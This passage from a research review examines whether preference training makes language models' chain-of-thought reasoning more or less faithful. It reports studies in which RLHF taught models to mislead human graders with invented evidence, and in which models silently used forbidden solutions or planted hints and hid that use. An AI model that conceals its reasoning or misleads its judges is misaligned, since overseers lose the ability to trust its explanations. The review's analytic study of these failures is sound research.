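| Second half of the steps missing | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
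| Question from another problem | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on their internal consistency and make little use of the problem. The Skywork model fits this conclusion, since it kept nearly all of its benefit without the question. The Llama outcome model fits less well, since deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had gained, as much as deleting the first half of the steps.

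The swapped questions also count against the conclusion that reward models ignore the question. A model that did so would choose the same solution whichever question came with it. But with the wrong question, all three models did about as badly as no selection at all, so they evidently compare the solution with the question when they have one. When they don't, the solution probably supplies much of the same information. For example, "120 ÷ 10 = 12" contains the tank's volume and the rate of inflow, but it doesn't show whether the drain was closed. A reward model that scores almost the same without the question may be matching numbers and subject matter while overlooking conditions like this.

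None of the edits put an invalid step into a complete solution, so the "consistency" in the paper's title is closer to whether a solution is complete and fits the question than to whether its steps are consistent with each other. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that an evaluator tuned for one criterion may not judge another well.

A process reward model can give a high score to a step that contradicts itself. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), one step required $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, yet the reward model scored it 0.973 out of 1, and the solution went on to a wrong answer. Song and colleagues suspect that annotators favour certain phrases, step lengths and styles, and that reward models learn these preferences along with correctness. They found internal features of the reward model that were more active on steps it had wrongly scored highly,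 and averaging out those features' influence improved accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. This is evidence that something besides correctness affects the scores, but it does not show that the annotators' preferences are the cause.

Standard training also limits preference-based reward models because it uses only their score at the end of a response. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models from seven base models. They picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given two whole responses. When given only the first halves, five of the seven were at chance, between 48% and 52%, and the other two reached 60%. Adding loss terms that made each intermediate score predict the final one raised accuracy on the first halves to as much as 89% with the same preference data. The data therefore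 contained information about the early part of a response that standard training did not use. However, a model that can predict which response a judge will prefer may still be unable to find a mistake in it.

### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models notice faulty reasoning. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. The test stops at the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, a later calculation can be correct in itself but use a wrong number from the step before.

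The experts' labels also show how often a right answer follows from faulty reasoning. The table's last two columns cover all solutions in the benchmark, including those with wrong answers.

| Source of problems | Right answers with a faulty chain | Flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed | Sound solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
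| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Models from 2024 or earlier wrote these solutions, so the rates do not describe current systems. What matters more is the trend that a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. On Omni-MATH, more than half of the correct answers came from solutions with faulty reasoning, and under the idealised formula, rewarding only the answer would not change that proportion.

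ProcessBench scores a judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 0. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Most specialised process reward models did worse. Three trained on value labels, which can be high even for a wrong step, scored between 27 and 32. One that Zheng and colleagues trained on human judgements of each step scored 56.5, though the models also differed in other ways.

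In Nikulkov's experiments with the modified loss, an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 23.7 on the same scale after training on general preference data and 44.9 after training on mathematics solutions labelled only by their final answers. Some of that difference must come from the subject matter. A Qwen reward model of similar size trained on step labels scored 73.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise found that a model trained on large-scale step annotation did best overall, while one trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very poorly.

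Even with step labels, a reward model can misjudge a step that looks wrong until one reads what follows. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a process reward model that also receives the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. Including the later steps reduced how often it flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7% of the cases analysed. Many of the wrongly flagged steps were exploratory detours that the solution later used. The larger version, with 14 billion parameters, scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, well below o1-mini.

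Scores for finding faulty steps fall sharply on harder problems. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer recent olympiad questions, most of which required proofs or other open-ended answers. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 solutions. A step failed if it lacked sufficient support or depended on an earlier error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions, and weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at deciding whether a whole solution was correct, but 69.7 at identifying the first wrong step. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures are better evidence of the effect of difficulty than of how well the best current judges perform.

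A judge may also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counts a rejection as correct only if the judge's reasons and the location of the error agree with the experts'. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 by this standard. Two others accepted more than 95% of valid proofs but correctly faulted only about 31% of the invalid ones. Requiring the right reasons lowered the models' average accuracy on invalid proofs by 12.3 points. Preference data omit the reasons, so a flawed proof rejected because of a mistaken objection would still be marked as worse, but training might then discourage something that was not wrong.

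### What human experts miss

The experts who labelled ProcessBench had trouble too. They hesitated over hard problems until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts out of five agreed. Among the remaining solutions, the first three experts agreed far more often on sound ones than on flawed ones, even for grade-school problems. Some of these disagreements were about where the error was, not whether there was one.

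*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests beyond mathematics, using long solutions with expert notes on their errors in medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. GPT-4 wrote the medical answers, to exam questions chosen because it usually got them wrong. A single clinician approved 92% of the sound answers but flagged only 44% of the flawed ones, and the clinician's account of what was wrong matched the reference in 34% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini approved every sound answer, flagged 78% of the flawed ones and gave a matching account for 66%. Haste probably doesn't explain the human result, since the clinicians who reviewed these answers could search online and reported a median of 29 minutes per question. Raters who rank several responses to a prompt are unlikely to spend that long on each one.

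People sometimes do better than the models. In Lojban, the human experts were much better than every model that Recchia and colleagues tested, both at spotting flawed sentences and at explaining the flaws.

The programming data come closest to the case that matters for preference training, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right conclusion. GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether a given program solved a given problem, and expert programmers found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues then tested how well other experts and newer models could explain what was wrong with an argument. The experts' explanations matched the reference 60% of the time when the argument defended a wrong verdict, but 26% of the time when a faulty argument defended the right one. The best models scored 61% and 24%, respectively.

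When the conclusion is right, readers have no warning that there is an error to look for, as they would if it were wrong. However, the 26% figure may make the experts seem worse at finding faults than they are. An argument can have several faults, and an expert who describes a different one from the reference counts as having failed. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge this possible ambiguity in the task.

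Better training and assistance can help judges notice more errors. According to *MedPRMBench* (2026), a process reward model built for medical reasoning caught 69% of the errors researchers had inserted into model-written chains, and 81% in another set of chains. Inserted errors may differ from those that models make naturally, and a detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. For human judges, Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

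### How much a weak signal can teach

The clinician's results can replace the assumed detection rate in the earlier worked example, where sound chains began at 75% of right answers and raters deducted 0.5 for a fault they noticed. If raters flag 44% of faulty chains and wrongly flag 8% of sound ones, sound chains have an average advantage of

$$0.5 \times (0.44 - 0.08) = 0.18.$$

The best model under the formula gives sound reasoning chains for 81% of its correct answers when the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.5, and for 95% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

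The effect reverses if persuasive wording adds 0.25 to the average reward of faulty chains, which outweighs the deductions and leaves those chains ahead by 0.07. The sound share then falls to 72% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 60% at $\beta = 0.1$. The result therefore depends more on which kind of chain has the higher average reward than on how many errors raters catch. Tests of error-finding cannot show which kind that is, because people taking them are told to look for faults. A rater who only has to choose the better response may see a fault and still prefer the response for its tone or completeness.

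These tests also cannot show how a model will reason after training on these judgements. The judges mostly assessed text that had not been optimised to please them. Preference training favours whatever the judge scores highly, including errors the judge overlooks, so the judge may miss more errors in the trained model's responses than it did in the test. But penalties for obvious contradictions might teach a model to check its work, which could remove subtle errors as well. The same test results are compatible with either outcome, and only training a model and examining its reasoning can show which one occurs.

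## Experiments that train on preferences between whole responses

Researchers can test whether judges miss more errors after preference training by having people grade a model's responses from before and after the training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-Coder. Both models are now old, so the study is best read as an early demonstration that ordinary training can lead judges to miss more errors.

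### Better arguments for wrong answers

Llama-2 answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. Wen and colleagues knew which passage answers were right because several readers had judged them without a time limit. The researchers checked each program with an average of 34 tests.

Llama-2 was trained against two reward models. One learned from comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses. The other was trained to predict people's verdicts on single answers and arguments. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so DeepSeek-Coder was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, much as a hurried person might check a program. Strictly, only the Chatbot Arena version is preference-based training, though all three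 rewards stand in for human approval.

People then graded the responses without knowing whether the model wrote them before or after RLHF. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The last column of the table covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

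| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were mistaken | Share of wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Verdicts on single answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to incorrect responses. The graders tried at least as hard after RLHF as before it. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

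Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, and graders noticed. After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers tended to stay on one side, but they also contained more convincing invented evidence and subtler causal fallacies. The steps therefore seem to have become more consistent with one another but no more valid. Wen and colleagues base these observations on reading examples and graders' comments, not on a count of contradictions, so they are only suggestive evidence against the strong form of the claim.

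The programs, by contrast, became harder to read. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which led graders to rely on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before RLHF. Yet the later program passed every test the grader wrote, while the earlier one tended to fail the first.

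In the passage task, the model stated its answer before arguing for it, so the argument could not have produced the answer. The results therefore concern how well a model justifies its answers, and they are little evidence of whether a chain of thought written before the answer is faithful. The reward models also seem not to have been given the passage, since Wen and colleagues list only the question, the options and the response as inputs. A reward model without the passage cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one.

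In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose. On a subset of 160 questions, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong responses misled graders far less than they had under the imperfect rewards. The arguments about passages did not become convincing, and graders often marked themselves as unsure. This is roughly what the theory predicts for an answer-only reward. It also suggests that the rewards standing in for human approval, rather than reinforcement learning alone, had made the arguments persuasive.

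### Using a forbidden solution without admitting it

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) looks more closely at whether a model's written reasoning reveals where its answer came from. It uses two tasks that give the model an incentive to conceal the source of its answer. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results.

In the Math Book task, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra question. Its prompt also contains a "math book" of three problems and two worked solutions, one of which is for the question the model has to answer. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In the BiasQA task, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about a person with a stated occupation, such as a toolmaker. The model's instructions are not to rely on stereotypes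 about who does which job.

It is impossible to tell from a single response whether the model used the forbidden information, so Ferreira and colleagues wrote a counterfactual version of each prompt, replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". If the model does better at algebra with the relevant solution present, it is probably using that solution, and if its reasoning seldom mentions the solution, it is doing so silently. A larger Llama model judged whether each response admitted using the forbidden information. Its judgments agreed with human labels 95% of the time on Math Book but only 79% on BiasQA, where it tended to label responses as admissions when they were not.

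Llama-3.1-8B broke the rule before any further training. When the model chose the most probable token at each step, the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 points, but the rate of admissions differed by only 1.6 points between the two prompts.

Ferreira and colleagues then used two Skywork reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, both trained on preference pairs. They first checked how the larger one scored responses. It scored right answers above wrong ones whether or not the response admitted using the solution. But when the prompt forbade using the solution, it scored right answers lower if they included an admission. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this kind of conflict between output and chain rewards.

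#### Selecting the best of 16 responses

Using a reward model to choose among a model's responses shows which ones it would reinforce in training, though the selection itself doesn't train the model. Selecting the best of 16 responses with the larger Skywork model raised Math Book accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. In BiasQA, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and admissions from 23.3% to 30.3%.

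The Math Book result is less damning than it looks. The accuracy gap between prompts with and without the solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so accuracy *without* the solution must have risen from about 56% to about 79%. Much of the improvement therefore came from selecting responses that were right anyway. Admissions also fell only slightly, from about seven of the 254 test questions to about four. Still, including the solution raised accuracy by 15 points after selection, and the model hardly ever mentioned it.

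The evidence that selection increased reliance on the forbidden information is clearer on BiasQA, where the gap between the original and neutral prompts grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions also rose, but much less than stereotyped answers did.

#### Training with DPO

For DPO, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They then counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was right (or stereotyped), the response did not mention using the forbidden information, and the answer to the counterfactual prompt was not right (or not stereotyped).

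They also tried to fix the reward. Before scoring a response, they compared its answer with an answer to the counterfactual prompt. If the comparison indicated that the model had used the forbidden information, they appended a sentence to the response saying so. The reward model could then penalise undisclosed use as it already penalised disclosed use. One version added the sentence whenever the two answers differed. A stricter version added it only when the original answer was right or stereotyped and the counterfactual one was not.

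The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations. "Single" refers to one response generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and "majority" refers to the majority answer among 16 samples.

| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
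| … confession if answers differ | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| … stricter confession | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| … confession if answers differ | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| … stricter confession | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary DPO made explanations less faithful in six of its eight comparisons, by about one to eleven points. Both exceptions came from the smaller reward model on BiasQA, where majority answers became noticeably more faithful without any repair. Two reward models from the same family can thus have opposite effects on the same model's faithfulness.

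The confessions worked well on BiasQA and poorly on Math Book. With the stricter version, sampled BiasQA answers were more faithful after training than before, but sampled Math Book answers were still less faithful. The same was true of answers chosen by best-of-16 selection with the larger reward model. The stricter confessions removed 41% of the accuracy gap between prompts with and without the solution in Math Book, and 71% of the corresponding gap in BiasQA. Adding a confession whenever the answers differed removed 9% of the gap in Math Book and 32% in BiasQA.

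The formula for the best model under a KL penalty may explain this. Suppose a model given a hard algebra question solves it honestly 10% of the time, copies the solution silently 30% of the time, copies it and says so 10% of the time, and answers wrongly 50% of the time. Let the reward be 1 for a right answer without an admission of copying, 0.5 for a right answer with one, and 0 for a wrong answer, and let the weight of the KL penalty be $\beta = 0.5$.

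| | Honest solution | Silent copying | Admitted copying | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Best model, ordinary reward | 20% | 59% | 7% | 13% |
| Best model, perfect confessions | 32% | 35% | 12% | 21% |

As with the lucky faulty chains in the earlier example, silent copying doubles under the ordinary reward because it replaces wrong answers on hard questions, where the model has few honest solutions. Confessions that identify every copied answer reduce silent copying to 35%, which is above its starting rate, because a right answer with a confession still scores higher than a wrong one. In BiasQA, by contrast, the other pronoun is always available and no less correct, so a model loses nothing when it stops relying on the stereotype.

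The repair also depends on knowing what to remove from the prompt. Ferreira and colleagues added the forbidden information themselves, so they knew what to remove, but they describe the need for good counterfactuals as a central difficulty in applying the method elsewhere. The stricter version also requires knowing the right answer, or at least which answer the forbidden information favours.

### Changes in how the answer depends on the chain

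Researchers can change a model's chain of thought, rather than the prompt, and see whether the answer changes too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, replaced a model's chain with either a correct solution or a corrupted one and measured the change in accuracy. To corrupt a chain, they put random digits into mathematical steps or negated the last third of the statements in a logical argument.

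On grade-school word problems, a correct chain raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74% to 100% and a corrupted one lowered it to 2%, so its answers depended heavily on the chain. On addition, neither change had a significant effect. In 65% of the addition problems, the model wrote a faulty chain and then gave the right answer, so addition provides many examples of silent corrections.

Bao and colleagues also held the chain fixed and changed the instructions around it. They reworded the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason like a detective instead of a mathematics teacher, or inserted a false suggestion about the answer. Ideally, neither change would affect the model's answer.

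The training experiment compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and Zephyr, a chat model made from the fine-tuned version with DPO. The table averages the size of the effects over six tasks in arithmetic, word problems and logic.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Effect of the chain on the answer | Effect of the instructions on the answer | Accuracy |
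|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.204 | 0.111 | 31.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.179 | 0.156 | 30.0% |
| After DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 27.5% |

DPO weakened the effects of both the instructions and the reasoning chain on the answer. Stray suggestions in the instructions therefore swayed the answer less, which is welcome, but a reader also learns less about the answer by checking the steps. Between fine-tuning and DPO, the chain's effect fell on word problems, multiplication and one of the logic tasks, but rose on LogiQA, a set of questions from reasoning exams.

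Part of the decline could be an artefact of lower accuracy, because the method measures effects as changes in accuracy, and corrupting the chain cannot lower accuracy much in a model that is usually wrong already. But accuracy fell by only 12% of its starting value between the pretrained model and the DPO model, while the chain's effect fell by 32%, so lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Preference training doesn't explain all of it either, because supervised fine-tuning weakened the link between chain and answer before DPO began. RLVR can also weaken this link. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for scoring image quality accurately and found that the chains became more useful while the scores came to depend on them less, especially in 7-billion-parameter models.

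In 2026, Arav Dhoot compared four public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3, taken after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Dhoot planted a wrong answer as a hint in metadata attached to each question. Each checkpoint gave 20 responses to each of 100 questions that the pretrained model could often answer unaided. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each response that followed the hint concealed its influence.

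The pretrained model followed the hint about one time in ten. Its concealment rate was the highest of the four training stages, mostly because it wrote rambling or empty reasoning chains. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often, and concealment fell to 0.43. After DPO, it followed the hint slightly less often, but concealment among the responses that followed it rose above 0.5. After RLVR, it followed the hint least often, and concealment stayed about the same.

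The style of concealment also changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, remarked that the metadata disagreed, and then gave the metadata's answer anyway. After DPO, it no longer voiced this doubt. In an estimated 42% of the cases, it silently altered a number, a sign or a calculation so that its working arrived at the planted answer. In an estimated 63%, it reinterpreted the question, for instance by redefining a variable or assuming unusual conditions. Claude made these estimates from the transcripts, and the categories overlap. In the tank problem, reinterpretation would mean seeing 15 minutes in the metadata and deciding that the drain must have been open. A reader could easily mistake this failure of assumption tracking for careful interpretation.

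Dhoot also compared ordinary responses with answers the model had to give immediately. Writing out the reasoning reduced unfaithful behaviour by 0.11 after supervised fine-tuning and by 0.13 after RLVR. After DPO, unfaithful behaviour was 0.02 higher with written reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. DPO therefore seems to have removed the benefit of reasoning, and RLVR, the next stage of training, restored it.

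These results cover one family of models and one kind of hint. A smaller test with 60 harder questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, gave similar but noisier results. The concealment rate is also hard to compare across stages because it counts only responses that followed the hint, and these are a different set at each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, roughly 8% of all responses followed the hint without admitting it. Since the model followed the hint less often after DPO, that share grew proportionally less than the concealment rate. If DPO mainly taught the model to resist the hint in cases where it would otherwise have admitted using it, the concealment rate would rise even though the model hid its use of the hint no more often. Hint tests on released models have the same problem, and they usually cannot separate the effects of different training stages.

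### DPO compared with rewards for right answers

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) give a more favourable account of DPO in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school word problems, using either DPO (about 1,200 preference pairs) or GRPO (a similar number of problems), and tested them on 200 questions. They concluded that DPO gives steadier gains across model sizes, while GRPO does better in large models.

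At 14 billion parameters, DPO and GRPO were almost equally accurate, with GRPO ahead by three questions out of 200. GRPO's explanations scored higher by a wider margin. A language model trained to recognise entailment scored how well the written reasoning implied a reference explanation, giving DPO 0.314 and GRPO 0.491. A larger model rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, giving DPO 0.576 and GRPO 0.748.

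Mohammadi and colleagues give no scores for the models before training, so their comparison ranks the two methods but cannot show that either one improved reasoning. Some of the results make an improvement doubtful. After DPO, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 16.5% of the questions correctly, about half as many as the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model. After GRPO, it answered only 5.5% correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, suited the 3-billion-parameter model badly. The rise in DPO's scores between small and large models reflects the models' size and how they responded to the settings, so it does not measure what DPO taught them.

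The two "faithfulness" scores also don't measure whether the chain produced the answer, since nobody changed a chain or a prompt to see whether the answer changed. They are closer to measures of step validity and agreement with a model solution, and GRPO's advantage is informative about those. GRPO's reward covered some of the reasoning directly, because it scored consistent numerical reasoning within the chain as well as right answers and correct formatting. The preference pairs recorded only which whole solution was better. We therefore can't tell whether preferences would have done as well if the judges had chosen between solutions based on the consistency of their numerical reasoning.

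### What was preferred and what the judge could see

Whether the judge could see the fault explains some of the disagreement between these experiments. Any reader can see an argument switch sides halfway through, and such arguments became less common in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Invented evidence, which is hard to spot in three minutes and impossible to spot without the passage, became more convincing. Copying from a forbidden solution leaves no trace in the response. DPO increased this copying in Math Book, and the confessions, which in effect made it visible, reduced it.

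The judge must also prefer the sounder response. An admission of copying is easy to see, but the Skywork reward model gave it a lower score when the prompt forbade copying. Ferreira and colleagues found that without that instruction, right answers scored highly with or without an admission, so the reward would have discouraged admissions much less.

Training can change a property as a side effect, in either direction, even when the judge doesn't see the property and has no preference that bears on it. No judge of Zephyr's responses would have seen what the model did with a corrupted chain, and a judge of OLMo-3's responses could not have seen the same answer given without a hint. The weaker link between chain and answer in Mistral-7B and the higher concealment in OLMo-3 may be such side effects. If so, they could differ with another set of preference pairs, just as the two Skywork models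 moved BiasQA results in opposite directions. Neither comparison can settle this, because both use finished checkpoints instead of varying only the preferences. Building preference pairs from faithfulness scores is a sharper test because it directly changes what is preferred.

There is less evidence on consistency across steps and assumption tracking than on faithfulness. None of these experiments counted contradictions between steps before and after preference training, or tested whether a model revised its answer when told that an assumption had failed. The best available evidence is the more consistent arguments that Wen and colleagues observed and the convenient reinterpretations in OLMo-3's chains. In both cases, the text seems more coherent but supports a wrong answer. Whole-response preferences can easily reward this kind of coherence, because a reader notices a contradiction sooner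 than premises that have changed to fit the conclusion.

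## Experiments that train on judgements of individual steps

Under the weak form of the claim, preference training could improve reasoning when judges assess the individual steps. Most of the experiments use correctness labels instead of ordinary preferences, so they test what a model can learn from judgements of its steps, but not what it would learn from a typical rater's preferences. The experiments also evaluate answers far more often than steps.

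### Answer feedback and step feedback

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They counted wrong answers and also had people check 200 right answers from each model for faulty steps, so that they could measure reasoning separately from accuracy.

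One version of the model learned from answers alone, by writing many solutions to each training problem and training on those with the right answer. Another version imitated the human-written solutions in the dataset. Their answers were about equally accurate, but 19.8% of the first version's right answers came from solutions with faulty steps, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In one case the trained model reached the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, by reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day".

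The table gives more results, in percent. In the last six rows, a reward model helped select the final solution from 96 samples; in the first three, it was selected by majority vote.

| Training | Reward model used for selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | None | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human steps | None | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then answers only | None | 20.2 | 12.1 |
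| Answers only | Trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of human steps | Trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human steps | Trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Reward model trained on answers | Trained on answers | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then reward model trained on answers | Trained on answers | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reward model trained on steps | Trained on steps | 12.9 | 3.8 |

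The third row is close to what the KL formula predicts for an answer-only reward, which is more right answers with about the same share of faulty chains among them. But the step counts are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a step counts as faulty only when both raters say so, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. For the imitating model, the corresponding figures are 4.8% and 18.0%.

Training a model to imitate good steps also differs from judging the steps it produces itself. The last two rows are closer to the second case, and they show no advantage for step labels. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The reward model trained only on final answers matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was probably easier for it than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this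 may be specific to mathematics, where a faulty step rarely leads to the right answer. It may not hold even throughout mathematics, because many correct answers to olympiad problems in ProcessBench came from faulty reasoning.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to competition problems and collected far more labels. People marked the correctness of about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each. A reward model built from GPT-4 learned to predict these labels. Each solution's score was the product of the model's estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. Selecting the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the same method scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and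 61.3% for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the step labels to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they graded the selected solutions by their answers. Their results show that training on step labels produces a better selector of solutions the model could already write. Later papers, such as *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), nonetheless cite this work as evidence that supervising steps improves a model's reasoning.

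### Preference pairs at the first wrong step

Step-DPO does train the model that writes the solutions. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, build each preference pair in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong answers.
2. GPT-4 or a person reads each solution until the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
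3. The model continues several times from the sound steps before the error. The first new step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step.

Suppose a model says that the drain is closed, subtracts 2 litres a minute for the drain anyway, and answers 15 minutes. The resulting pair would be:

- *Shared beginning:* "The drain is closed, so no water leaves the tank. Water enters at 10 litres a minute."
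- *Chosen step:* "The volume therefore rises by 10 litres a minute."
- *Rejected step:* "Subtracting the 2 litres a minute that go down the drain leaves 8 litres a minute."

The loss is the DPO loss with steps in place of responses, so $g$ now depends on the earlier steps $s_{<k}$ that both candidates follow:

$$g(s) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, s_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, s_{<k}).$$

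In ordinary DPO, the two solutions usually differ from the first line, so training also lowers the probability of any sound steps at the start of the rejected solution. Here, training directly lowers the probability of only the faulty step. The rejected step in this pair also happens to contradict the assumption in line 1, which the chosen step keeps to, so the method could be used to teach a model to stay consistent.

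Data collection starts from wrong answers, so it never includes the original tank solution, which contradicts itself but still answers 12. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning scheme with the same gap. The reward for a wrong solution depends on how far it gets before its first error, but a right answer always receives a reward of 1. The third stage of Lai and colleagues' method can even select a faulty step as the chosen one if the continuation reaches the right answer by luck, so they use GPT-4 or human checks to filter out such steps.

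With about 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised accuracy on the MATH competition problems by 1.0 point for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and by 3.0 points for a 72-billion-parameter one. In a comparison using 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO raised the larger model's accuracy from 61.7% to 62.5%, while Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. Lai and colleagues did not measure whether the steps became more valid, though they do show a corrected step in an example they picked. Before training, the 72-billion-parameter model excluded 12 from a list of integers below 12.25 because 12 was "not strictly less than 12.25", and after training it kept the 12.

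Step-DPO's gains in accuracy look smaller in a retest. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) evaluated four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The Step-DPO team had released two of them, and the researchers trained the other two with that team's code and data. Accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.8 and +1.2 points. On two sets of less familiar problems, accuracy fell in five of eight comparisons. The researchers did not retest the largest models, which had gained the most.

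Their own method gives every step a weight in the loss instead of using only the first wrong one, and it improved MATH accuracy by 1.5 to 2.4 points. The weights come from a reward model trained on labels that count every step as correct if the solution's final answer is right. All four lines of the self-contradicting tank solution would therefore get a positive label. The reward model could still learn that such lines usually lead to wrong answers, as the reward model trained on final answers did in 2022, but a gain from this method is weak evidence about judging steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes another common way to create step pairs, using a tree search that prefers the step with the higher estimated value. These estimates have the same weakness if they are based on how often a step leads to the right answer.

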